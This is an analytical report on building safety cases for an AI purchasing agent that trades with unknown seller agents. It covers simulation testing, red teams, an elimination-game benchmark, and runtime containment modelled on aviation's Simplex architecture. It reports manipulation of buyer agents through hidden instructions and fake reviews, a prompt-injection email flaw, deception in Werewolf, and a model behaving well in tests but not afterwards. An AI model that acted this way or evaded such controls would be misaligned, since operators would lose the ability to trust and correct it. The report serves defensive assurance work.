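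*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Agents scored lower on hard tasks and higher on moderately difficult ones with simulated customers than with people in four countries. A developer therefore cannot correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated success rate.

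These results apply only indirectly to sellers' agents. A seller's agent is itself a language model, so a simulation could in principle copy it exactly, but the developer would need the agent's model, instructions and tools. A cooperative stand-in would be especially misleading in tests of hard bargaining.

Simulations are better at finding weaknesses than at measuring how often they will matter. *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), describes a simulated market where customers' agents search for businesses, talk to the businesses' agents and pay them. In one experiment, a business tried to attract customers with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to several.

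Sonnet 4.5 had a different weakness. When Bansal and colleagues tested how agents choose between offers, it accepted the first proposal every time in some conditions. Every model they tested favoured the first proposal, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. A seller could exploit this bias by replying fastest, without lying or hiding instructions, so a developer that tested only for manipulation would have missed it.

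The size of the market also affected the results. When Bansal and colleagues gave customers' agents 100 search results instead of three, the value customers got from their purchases fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Developers have since replaced these models, and all the businesses were synthetic, so we can infer little about a current agent from the exact figures. But the pattern is a reason to test at the scale of the intended market.

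### Partners that the developer has not seen

If a developer keeps adjusting an agent until it does well against the same simulated sellers, the agent may learn those sellers' habits instead of a general skill. Machine-learning researchers guard against this by holding back part of their data for a final test. Melting Pot, a 2021 benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, applied the idea to social situations by testing agents with unfamiliar partners.

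The Concordia Contest applied the same approach to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on its 2024 round, in which 25 teams submitted agents. The teams could practise on public scenarios, such as haggling over fruit or organising a strike, but the final test used 14 scenarios with partners they had not seen. Copies of the submitted agent were in the majority in "resident" scenarios, while in "visitor" scenarios the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the others. The visitor role is closer to a purchasing agent's position on the open web.

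The agents averaged about 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Several participants reported much higher scores in practice than in the final test, which Smith and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. All the agents ran on the same small model, now long out of date, and the scores measured cooperation rather than safety. Still, the drop in scores is a good reason to distrust results from tests with only familiar partners.

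Hidden partners can still be too similar to the practice ones. In Concordia, the organisers designed both, so the final test mainly showed how agents coped with new ideas from the same people. A developer could make the purchasing agent's test harder by keeping all seller agents that run on one company's models out of practice and saving them for the final test.

The developer could also test its agent against agents released after its own was finished. For example, it could freeze its agent in January and test it in July against sellers' agents that came out in between. This is the closest a test can come to counterparts that do not exist yet, because the sellers' agents did not exist when the developer finished its own.

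A record of such tests supports a modest forecast. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected probability of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the purchasing agent has stayed safe with 18 new sellers' models in a row, the same formula gives a 19/20, or 95%, chance that it will stay safe with the next one. This assumes that future models will resemble past ones about as much as the past ones resembled each other, which would be false after a sudden advance in persuasion.

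### Red teams and shared arenas

Reid and colleagues recommend that a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, play the counterpart. This is the most direct way to test an agent against a seller that is looking for a case where the agent fails. The team should try persuasion as well as technical attacks. They cite an experiment with Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the deceivers among them. Agents playing the deceivers won 70% of the games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent people.

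If the red team obtains the price limit, it has refuted the universal claim. If it fails, the strength of the evidence depends on how hard it tried. A developer might report that five experts with full access to the agent's instructions spent 200 hours without success. This supports a claim about attackers with similar skill, access and time, but the evidence will weaken as new models make attacks easier.

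A shared arena is one way to organise the joint testing described earlier. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme plan from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes an arena that would be open to entrants worldwide. Each agent would receive a task and a set of security policies, such as keeping certain data private, and organisers would score it on both. Some entrants would take part purely as red teams, trying to make other agents break their policies. ARIA also plans to record the state of the competition every quarter, including the best agents and red teams.

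Arena opponents can improve between rounds, unlike most simulated sellers, and they can expose failures that a developer would not have thought of. A developer could also measure how quickly evidence goes out of date by running the same version of its agent against the entrants from successive quarters. But an arena cannot support an average claim, which needs a representative sample of the market. Entrants choose to take part and compete for prizes, and a fraudulent seller has no reason to enter its real agent.

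### The same agents under different rules

Most of these methods change the counterparts and watch what the agent does. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) instead keeps the agents fixed and changes one rule of the system around them. The study's benchmark, IABench-CA, tests rules for who bears the loss when a group fails.

Three agents start with 12 units of resources between them and have three rounds to contribute enough to reach a shared threshold. If they fall short, a rule determines which of them the game eliminates. Elimination stands for consequences such as shutting an agent down or restricting its use. Similarly, several buyers' agents might have to commit to 100 servers between them to get a bulk discount, and the platform would drop the smallest buyer if they fell short.

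Chen tried five rules. Under "all or nothing", all the agents stay until the end, and all are eliminated if the group has still failed. The other four rules remove one agent after each failed round: a random one, the one the agents vote for, the poorest or the richest. The 12 units can be split in 19 ways, and each split has 12 possible thresholds, which makes 228 contexts. Chen ran all of them under every rule with seven populations, each consisting of copies of a single model, for a total of 33,924 games.

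The table gives the average share of agents eliminated.

| Model | All or nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 15% | 32% | 34% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 18% | 35% | 19% | 42% |
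| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

Changing only the rule moved the share by 22 percentage points for GPT-4.1 nano and by 58 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, with the other models in between. The all-or-nothing rule was safest for six of the seven models, but it eliminated 41% of the Gemini 3 Pro agents. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for four of the other models. An operator that chose its rule by testing one model could therefore end up with a much more dangerous rule when its users switched to another.

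For each of the seven models, eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule in any of the 228 contexts. Under that rule, a poorest agent was eliminated in 30% to 87% of the games. In one context, the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and need 10 to reach the threshold. The two richer agents could reach it by themselves, but if nobody contributes in the first round, the poorest agent is eliminated first.

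Chen also compared the models with a simulated group that plays the most cooperative strategy each rule allows, apart from occasional random mistakes. Under the rule against the poorest, this group lost 4% of its agents, and every model lost more, by 11 to 67 percentage points. The comparison is less useful for some other rules. Under random elimination, for example, the simulated group lost 79% of its agents, so a model could do better and still lose most of its agents.

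In Chen's games with GPT-5.1, a short test would have greatly overstated the benefit of hiding a rule from the agents. When Chen deleted the sentence that named the poorest agent as the one at risk but kept the rule in force, the share of one-round games in which a poorest agent was eliminated fell from 81% to 22%. Over three rounds, the share fell only from 87% to 65%, because the agents worked out the hidden rule by watching who was eliminated.

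The game is deliberately simple, its agents cannot talk to each other, and its standard instructions tell them to survive and become the richest. When given a cooperative goal instead, GPT-5.1 still eliminated a poorest agent in 68% of games, so the competitive instruction explains only part of the effect.

Chen never mixed the models, which is a more important limit for open markets. Seven models can form 84 different groups of three if a model can appear more than once, and Chen tested only the seven single-model groups. Testing the rest with the same number of games per group would take more than 370,000 further games, even without varying which model held which share of the resources. A developer also cannot safely infer the mixed results from the single-model ones, because Akkil and colleagues saw the same models behave differently in mixed groups.

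### Chen's safety-case template

Chen turns this kind of test into a template for a safety case. The hazard is that a group of agents collapses, or shifts its losses onto a vulnerable member, because of how the rule interacts with the models. The operator sets maximum rates for both outcomes, runs trials with its own agents and resources, and rejects any rule that exceeds either maximum. The argument consists of five claims.

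| Claim | What the operator must show | On the open web |
|---|---|---|
| C1: setting and population | It has measured the resources and the threshold, and the deployed models are the exact versions it tested | It can fix the version of its own agent at most |
| C2: rule | It has described how far the rule concentrates losses, whether it names who bears them, and whether they fall on richer or poorer agents | Possible for rules that the company sets or can read, such as escrow terms |
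| C3: known hazards | The rule avoids the conditions that proved dangerous for this setting and population | Possible only for the populations it has tested |
| C4: acceptance | In its own trials, collapse and exploitation stay within their limits, enough agents survive, and results do not drift too far over repeated use | The trials must use stand-ins for unknown sellers |
| C5: monitoring | It watches the remaining risks after deployment | Possible for the company's own transactions |

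The template's strengths are that it ties each approval to a named population, sets the pass marks in advance and lists defeaters, including model updates, collusion, hidden communication and differences between the trials and real use. Few of the arguments developers have published are as explicit about which agents the evidence covers.

But the company cannot meet C1 in an open environment, because it can neither learn nor fix which versions the sellers run. C3 and C4 are then much weaker, because both concern the population that C1 was supposed to fix. Chen wrote the template for an operator that configures the whole group, so this limits where the template applies but is not a mistake in it.

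The company could satisfy C1 by dealing only with agents that can prove they run a tested version. It would then be making a class claim, with attestation used to check membership, and would no longer be trading in an open environment. It would also have to turn away honest sellers each time they updated.

Some of Chen's evidence is useful even without C1. Rules that name the poorest agent were dangerous in all seven populations, so a designer has good reason to avoid them whoever the counterparts are. Given seven results out of seven, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the expected probability that an eighth model would show the same danger at 8/9, or 89%. That may be too high, since the seven models came from only three developers.

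### What re-certification can repair

Chen requires the operator to repeat the certification after any change to the model, the instructions, the rule or the way the agents work together. This works well for changes that the company makes itself, such as moving its purchasing agent to a new model, because it can delay the release until the trials are complete. It can also repeat the trials before a marketplace's rules change if the marketplace's operator announces the change in advance.

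A seller's update should also trigger new trials, but the company may never hear of it. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring an agent against an internal baseline to detect drift in its behaviour, even when the company cannot see what has changed outside. The company could run the same test negotiations every week and compare the results with live ones. If the agent starts making larger concessions to real sellers but behaves as before in the tests, the sellers have probably changed. If both sets of results change, the problem is more likely to be in the company's own agent.

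Failures in live negotiations can quickly reveal a large change in the failure rate, if the company can see them. If the rate rises from 0.1% to 5.1%, the company has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure within 58 negotiations. A rise to 0.2% could take thousands of negotiations to recognise. The company may never discover a leaked price limit, so even a large rise in such leaks could go unnoticed.

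Once the company knows something has changed, it still needs suitable counterparts for the new trials. It can buy access to a newly released model, but it cannot obtain a seller's private instructions or records of past negotiations. If the sellers are adapting to the purchasing agent, they can study the re-certified version and adapt to that too.

Re-certification also cannot undo what the agent did under an outdated certificate. The agent may have signed contracts and disclosed information after the population changed but before the new trials ended. The company can suspend the agent as soon as it suspects a change, but its losses up to that point depend on how much the agent could spend, sign and disclose.

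## How much of the argument can runtime containment carry?

Runtime containment can support a firm claim about how much money the purchasing agent could lose, even to sellers that nobody has tested it against. It supports much weaker claims about what the agent discloses and how its trading affects other buyers. Aviation engineers have long contained controllers they cannot fully trust, and they are strict about when the containment guarantee applies.

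### A fallback that takes over from the pilot

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a hard turn over the Arizona desert. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then detected an imminent collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

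Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this rescue to introduce run-time assurance, aviation's name for this kind of containment. The system would have worked the same way if the pilot had been distracted or a faulty autopilot had been flying. Because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the main controller works, engineers can change that controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the approach for machines that learn, as a complement to design, testing and verification.

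The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s. It pairs an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler, verified one. A monitor switches to the simpler controller before the advanced one can cause an accident. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a second one based on the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

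The standards body ASTM set out the parts of such a system in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), better known as F3269. It wrote the standard mainly for drones with software that cannot pass the usual certification, including machine learning. The last column of the table below applies the same parts to the purchasing agent.

| Part | On the F-16 | Around the purchasing agent |
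|---|---|---|
| Complex function, which nobody has assured | The pilot | The language model |
| Input manager | Checks the flight data | Reads the price and payee from the order itself |
| Safety monitor | Predicts whether the recovery path would hit the ground | Compares each order with the company's limits |
| Switch | Gives control to the autopilot | Passes the order on or blocks it |
| Recovery function | Rolls the wings level and pulls up | Leaves the order unsigned and alerts an employee |

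It may seem odd to class a licensed pilot as unassured, but ASTM points out that pilots are occasionally disoriented or incapacitated.

### When the guarantee holds

The guarantee holds only if the monitor can detect the danger, the fallback has a safe state to reach, and the switch happens early enough for the fallback to reach it.

ASTM combines the first two conditions in its definition of coverage. If M is the set of situations in which the monitor reliably detects misbehaviour, and R is the set in which a fallback can keep the system safe, then

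coverage = M ∩ R

The guarantee applies only where M and R overlap. If M contains 95% of the situations an aircraft might meet and R contains 90%, the overlap could be as small as 85%. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that revised the standard, explains that designers must fill any gap with another monitor or fallback, or forbid the aircraft to operate there.

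A system can be beyond rescue before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, which no controller can save. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs about 125 metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, it travels another 22 metres first, so the response must begin at least 147 metres from the wall. F3269 requires designers to account for the whole delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

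The safe state depends on the machine. A car can stop, but an ordinary aeroplane in flight cannot, so its fallback might be to circle at a safe height.

The monitor and fallback must also be trustworthy. Nagarajan and colleagues say that both need the same level of assurance that the function they contain would otherwise have needed. That would be hard to achieve for a language model that checks another model's orders, but a short program that compares a price with a limit could meet the requirement.

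### Limits around a language model

A language agent acts through tools, which are programs that send messages, search databases or make payments. Ordinary software can therefore inspect an action before it happens. This makes the timing condition easier to meet than it is for a diving aircraft, because a payment can wait for a check.

The check has to run outside the model, because a persuasive seller may talk the agent into ignoring a spending limit that appears only in its instructions. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) place checks before and after each tool call, and add budgets, restricted permissions and a way for a person to take over.

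| Control | What it limits | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: only the tools and data the task needs | The kinds of action the agent can take | Foresight about what the tools can do in combination |
| Limit per deal | The payment on one deal | Counting fees and later charges |
| Rate limit | The number of deals in a given time | Counting every copy of the agent |
| Circuit breaker: automatic suspension at a threshold | Further losses after a warning sign | A sign that appears early enough |
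| Delayed settlement | Losses discovered before a payment is final | Someone checking during the delay |
| Human approval | Large or irreversible commitments | A reviewer with enough time and information |

Least privilege includes controlling where the agent can connect. Reid and colleagues recommend a list of approved services, so that the agent can read a web address in a seller's message but can't connect to it unless the service is on the list. Otherwise a seller could draw the agent onto a channel where the company's checks don't apply.

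If the agent makes 50 deals an hour and each human review takes three minutes, reviewing them all would occupy two and a half people full-time. Most companies would therefore reserve human approval for the deals that could do the most damage.

Circuit breakers have a different problem, false alarms. While the F-16 system was in development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary rescue would probably make pilots turn it off. If a circuit breaker wrongly tripped on 1% of deals, an agent making 400 deals a day would stop about four times daily, and its operators would soon want to raise the threshold.

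### What a $200 limit can prove

Suppose the company lets its agent buy routine supplies. Payment software caps each deal at $200 and allows no more than 50 deals in any 60 minutes. Employees check the records often enough to detect a failure and stop the agent within two hours. The most the company can lose in payments is

$200 per deal × 50 deals per hour × 2 hours = $20,000

This bound assumes that every deal is for the full $200 and that the company receives nothing of value. It holds whatever the counterpart does, like any limit that software outside the model enforces.

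The company still has to justify each figure. The $200 must include delivery, tax and any renewal the agent could agree to. The maximum loss also depends on how the software counts deals. If its counter reset at the start of each clock hour, a failure from 12:59 to 14:59 could include 150 deals and cost $30,000.

The two-hour figure is the weakest, because it depends on people noticing that something is wrong. If a failure began on Friday evening and nobody checked for 60 hours, the loss could reach $600,000. The company can avoid relying on people to notice by having the software suspend the agent once it has spent $20,000 since the last review.

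The software must allow for the agent's next step. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method for physical systems, which is to switch while one more step still cannot take the system out of the safe region. Here, one step is a $200 deal. If the software can act only after a payment, it must suspend the agent as soon as its spending passes $19,800.

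Delayed settlement could reduce the loss further. If payments became final after three hours and the company could cancel them free of charge until then, detection within two hours would save all the money.

The agent's developer faces a much larger sum. If 1,000 companies each run one copy under these limits, and a flaw in the model makes every copy fail at once, the total loss is 1,000 × $20,000, or $20 million, even though each company's claim would still be true. The developer may not know the total, because its customers set the limits. A customer that allowed $2,000 per deal would add $200,000.

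A developer could make certain limits a condition of use. It could also release the agent to only 100 companies at first, which would hold the total to $2 million. An emergency stop for all copies would also limit the total. If one company noticed the failure within 30 minutes and the developer immediately suspended every copy, no copy could have made more than 50 deals, so the total would be at most $10 million.

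### A limit that had already changed

The calculation assumes that the software applies the company's current limits. In the marketplace purchase described earlier, the procurement agent checked its limit only once, before the company halved it, so it could commit the company to up to $10,000 more than intended.

Reid and colleagues recommend that the agent ask for confirmation before it closes the deal. Having the payment software read the limit at that moment would be safer still, because an agent that skipped one check could also skip asking for confirmation.

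Even then, a change takes time to reach the software. The hourly limit allows the agent to make all 50 deals in quick succession, so if the company withdrew the agent's authority and the message took five minutes to arrive, the agent could spend $10,000 in the meantime. The company should include this delay in its calculation, as F3269 requires for aircraft.

A limit can also become too loose without anyone changing it. A manager may have chosen $200 per deal when the company ran ten copies of the agent. If the company now runs 1,000, the same limit allows a hundred times the total loss.

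### Do language agents need three layers?

Many hazards are harder to count than spending. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single layer of checks can make a language agent safe, and they propose three layers, each with its own assume-guarantee contract. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) had already combined Simplex with such contracts. The 2026 proposal attaches a probability to each contract.

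Bensalem and colleagues use the example of a care robot that must visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if they need it.

| Layer | When it checks | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | Rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours |
| Operational | After the robot observes its surroundings, before it acts | Blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
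| Functional | Continuously while the robot acts | Stops the robot when a resident enters the corridor |

Each layer's guarantee supplies the assumption that the next layer needs. If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, then

P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

If each probability is 99%, the whole system is safe at least 97% of the time, and the layers do not have to fail independently for this to hold. An exact figure requires conditional probabilities:

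P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

Here p_O|U is the probability that the operational layer works given that the user layer has worked, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional layer works given that the other two layers have.

A 97% guarantee would be weak protection for a busy purchasing agent. At 50 deals an hour, it would allow an average of up to 1.5 unsafe deals an hour. The company would still need a spending limit to restrict how much each one could cost.

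The proposal's main premise is that different kinds of safety depend on information that arrives at different times. That is convincing for the robot, because nobody can know before it sets out whether a resident will step into its path. But the premise supports checking at several moments, which a single program could do. Bensalem and colleagues count such a program as an implicit three-layer design, so their claim is less restrictive than it first appears. Three layers also suit a robot better than a purchasing agent, which would naturally be checked before it contacts a seller, before it discloses anything and before it commits.

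It is harder to accept a second premise, that the user layer can settle authorisation before the agent starts. An agent approved only at the start would repeat the mistake in the marketplace purchase. The design lets the lower layers send a plan back for revision, but Bensalem and colleagues list changes to limits during execution as an open problem.

The probabilities are also hard to measure. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier steps, so standard methods for independent samples do not apply. Every model update also requires new estimates. Bensalem and colleagues describe their bounds as a "certification target rather than deployable certificates".

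The design's biggest limitation for an open market is that it covers only one agent. The user layer checks that a request comes from an authorised person, but it does not certify messages from other agents. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to a verified person. This could stop a seller's message that pretends to be an order from the buyer's manager, but it would not stop a seller from giving a false delivery date, because that message does come from the seller.

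The case for checks outside the model does not depend on the three-layer argument. Bensalem and colleagues report that AgentSpec, a tool that enforces written rules on agents, prevented unsafe actions in more than 90% of cases involving coding agents. Another tool, Agent-C, achieved perfect compliance with its rules in retail and airline tests. These results are encouraging for hazards that someone can describe in a rule.

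### Disclosures and permitted actions

A spending limit does not limit what a seller learns, and the company cannot take back a message the seller has read. An agent may also disclose information before anyone can intervene. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since repaired, that could let a specially written email expose sensitive data without any action by the user.

The company therefore has to act before the message leaves. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents work with placeholders while separate software inserts the real values that each recipient is allowed to see. The company could similarly keep its maximum price in a program that shows the agent only whether an offer is acceptable.

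Even yes-or-no answers reveal something. Suppose a seller knows that the maximum is between $10,000 and $20,000. Each answer lets it halve the range, so ten answers would narrow it to about $10. A limit of three answers would leave a range of $1,250 if the seller used this method, although a lucky guess could reveal more. The limit makes a precise leak less likely, but it is less firm than a cap on spending.

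Harm can also come from actions that every limit permits. If the agent makes 100,000 purchases a year and overpays by 20 cents on each, the company loses $20,000, the same as the worst case in the earlier calculation, but no single order would look wrong.

Price matching is even harder to contain. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors after those competitors adopted pricing software. The programs were not language models and had no explicit way to communicate, but the result shows that this kind of harm also occurs outside simulations. A monitor that covers only one company's transactions could not detect the hazard, so it would fail the first condition for run-time assurance. The company selling the goods would also have little incentive to install a better monitor, because it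 profits from the higher prices.

### When stopping is not safe

Blocking an order is a safe fallback only if the company can manage without the goods. Suppose the agent is replacing a supplier. It cancels the old contract, and a circuit breaker suspends the agent before it can sign the new one. The circuit breaker has worked correctly, but the company now has no supplier.

Aviation engineers try to ensure that each action leaves a safe action available, a property that Hobbs and colleagues call viability. The company could do the same by requiring the agent to sign the new contract before cancelling the old one. The company might have to pay two suppliers for a week, but it could stop the agent at any point without interrupting its supplies.

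Software could enforce this order by checking for a safe way out before each step. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback controller. In one of their case studies, the method prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The check is easier for a purchasing system, which only has to confirm that the new contract exists before allowing the cancellation.

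In some tasks, no order of steps avoids the problem. A fault might appear after an agent has promised a customer a finished machine but bought only half the parts. If the agent stops, the company owes a penalty for late delivery, and if it continues, the fault may cause further losses. The company should add the cost of stopping to its loss bound for such a task, or keep the task away from the agent.

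### What a narrower agent costs

The surest way to contain an agent is to give it very little to do. Reid and colleagues think this suits simple tasks that need more flexibility than ordinary software offers. They list Buddy, an agent from the Australian hardware chain Bunnings, among tools that give standard answers or help customers choose from a catalogue. But an agent this limited could not negotiate for servers.

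Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a containment layer could block every action and still count as safe. They point to one system, VeriGuard, that reduced successful attacks almost to zero without substantially reducing the number of tasks its agents completed. This is encouraging, but strict rules may be less workable when agents bargain with unknown agents.

The designers of the F-16 collision-avoidance system took this problem seriously enough to rank preventing collisions last among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues say this surprising order was critical to the system's acceptance. To decide when the system should intervene, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then treated a rescue as a nuisance unless it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

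A company can make a similar judgement with its own figures. Suppose it lowers the limit per deal from $200 to $50, which cuts the worst two-hour loss from $20,000 to $5,000. If 40 of the agent's 400 daily deals exceed the new limit, an employee must spend two hours a day reviewing them. At $50 an hour over 250 working days, that costs $25,000 a year. The change saves at most $15,000 per failure, so it pays for itself only if the worst case would otherwise happen more than about five times in three years.

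The company could get more from containment by restricting the actions it cannot undo. Searching catalogues and comparing public prices need few limits, while accepting new contract terms or sending confidential specifications may justify review by an employee every time. The agent would keep much of its usefulness, and employees would spend their time on decisions where a mistake can't be reversed.

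The developer may still want a lower spending limit than its customers would choose. The $50 limit reduces the loss from a rare failure by at most $15,000 for one company, but by up to $15 million across 1,000 copies that fail together.

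## How should a safety case divide the work between advance claims and runtime containment?

A company should decide separately for each harm whether to rely on runtime containment or a pre-deployment claim. Containment works best for harms that software can limit, such as overspending. Nobody can reverse a leak of confidential information, so the company needs good evidence before release that its agent will not cause one. Some researchers would rely much more on containment, and others much more on pre-deployment claims.

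### The argument for containment first

Containment is attractive mainly because a limit such as a $200 payment cap doesn't depend on predicting how other agents will behave. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that safety should come from the software around a model rather than its training. Training covers a limited range of situations and may work less well in new ones, whereas a list of permitted tools stays the same whoever contacts the agent.

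Ng and colleagues reviewed 52 publicly reported failures of language models and agents from March 2016 to January 2026. They judged that layered controls outside the model could have fully prevented 40 of them and reduced the harm in another 11. The exception was Meta's CICERO, an agent that plays the board game Diplomacy, whose failure they attributed mainly to its internal goals. The count probably overstates how well containment works, because naming the right control after a failure is much easier than installing it beforehand. Ng and colleagues treat the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as proof of what caused each failure.

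Safety engineers Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar position in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025). They consider it intractable to align a model whose workings nobody understands. They want engineers to treat the model as an untrusted component and check it from outside, with the goal of "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI".

A runtime check also has far fewer possibilities to cover than a test programme. Before release, a developer has to consider every combination of seller, product, price and message. When the agent places an order, all of these are fixed, and the software has to check only that order. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) makes this point about software that modifies itself while running. *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (Gallina, Cârlan and colleagues,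 2022) describes the same difficulty with convoys of vehicles and fleets of robots, which can combine in too many ways for engineers to assure every combination in advance.

### The argument for advance claims first

Containment doesn't help if the harm is complete before anyone detects it, as when an agent leaks its price limit. It also depends on claims made before deployment, such as the claim that every payment passes through the containment software. If the company doesn't check these claims before release, it may discover a mistake only when containment fails.

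Even a limit that works perfectly can allow a lot of harm. A series of actions can break a system-wide constraint even when each action is permissible, which *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes as perhaps the most fundamental challenge for agents. A limit of $20,000 between daily reviews would allow the purchasing agent to waste $5 million over 250 working days, and small overpayments are hard to notice. To argue that the real losses will be small, the company needs evidence about how the agent normally behaves.

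*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of methods for validating agents, concludes that runtime assurance is necessary but cannot replace other evidence. Most of the monitoring research it covers describes local safeguards without connecting them to the system's requirements, simulations or audit records.

### How each side can reply

Supporters of containment can accept that their controls need testing in advance. That does little to justify relying on a language model, which is much harder to test than a short payment program. Containment can also prevent some leaks by keeping the secret from the agent altogether.

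Another objection is that a very capable model might get around external limits. Ng and colleagues reply that such a model could also behave well during tests and badly afterwards. That is a fair answer to anyone who would rely on tests instead, but it doesn't show that the limits would hold.

Ng and colleagues also want the surrounding software to require proof that an agent has finished its task. For the purchasing agent, this might be an order record and a delivery receipt that match the company's request. Only two of the 12 agent systems they examined documented such a check. The check could reveal a bad purchase, but only after the agent has acted. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that preventing a destructive action requires an earlier control, such as human approval.

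Supporters of advance claims can point out that an agent cannot work without some sensitive information. A seller needs a specification before it can quote a price, and deciding how much to reveal may take judgement that a simple rule cannot capture. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correctness is hard to specify or check for general-purpose agents.

Good behaviour also keeps the work of containment manageable. If the agent makes 400 deals a day and gets 5% of them wrong, employees have 20 problems to handle each day. At an error rate of 0.1%, they have two every five days. Qi and colleagues similarly expect training to reduce how often agents behave unsafely, and runtime controls to catch much of the unsafe behaviour that remains.

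The company can resolve much of the disagreement by considering one harm at a time. If ordinary software can check an action before it happens, the company should claim a firm limit and test the software. If software can't check the action, but the company can detect and reverse the harm in time, a recovery plan may be enough. For an irreversible harm, the company should remove the data or permission that makes it possible, or gather evidence about the agent's behaviour before release. If the company can neither limit a harm nor observe it, the safety case should explicitly exclude it.

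### A complete case for the purchasing agent

The following safety case applies this approach to an agent that buys routine computer parts on the open web. All figures are illustrative. The agent makes 400 deals a day, averaging $40 each. Payment software limits it to $200 per deal and 50 deals in any 60 minutes, and suspends it before its spending since the last daily review can exceed $20,000.

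The company treats a seller as known if the seller has a verified owner and a signed statement that its agent runs a model version the company has tested. All other sellers are unfamiliar. A bad deal is one for the wrong goods, on terms the company has not approved, or at more than 10% above the best public price.

The top claim is that the agent will be acceptably safe for this work over the next 90 days, excluding harms that arise across the whole market. The argument has six parts, each owned by the person who must act if that part fails.

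| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Defeaters | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent pays at most $20,000 between reviews, whatever sellers do | Code inspection; 10,000 attempts to exceed the limits, including simultaneous orders | Every payment passes through the software; the $200 includes fees and renewals | A seller charges a stored card later; copies of the agent keep separate counts | Finance director |
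| 2. With known sellers, the agent accepts a bad deal in at most one negotiation in 1,000 | 3,000 independent test negotiations without a bad deal, which support this rate with 95% confidence | The tests resemble real negotiations; sellers run the versions they state | A seller changes its model silently; the agent's memory alters its behaviour; the testers miss a bad deal | Head of testing |
| 3. With unfamiliar sellers, the agent only collects quotes on a standard form, and an employee decides | Trials with 400 sellers' agents that the developers had never seen | The company can wait for a decision; the form has no space for free text | An unfamiliar seller passes as a known one; employees approve quotes without reading them | Purchasing manager |
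| 4. The agent cannot send a seller the company's maximum price, or any detail not cleared for that seller | Inspection of where data can flow; tests with marked values planted in company records | A separate program holds the maximum price; every message passes through a filter | Sellers work out the price from the agent's decisions, or combine what they know | Head of information security |
| 5. The controls behind claims 1, 3 and 4 work, and an employee can stop the agent within five minutes | A full test before release; monthly drills on the live system | The drills resemble a real emergency | Someone bypasses a control to save time; the stop command fails to arrive | A safety engineer outside the agent's team |
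| 6. The case excludes price-fixing and shortages across the market | Logs showing that the agent never passes one seller's quote to another | The company's own records cannot reveal these harms | The excluded risk is greater than the company believes | Chief executive |

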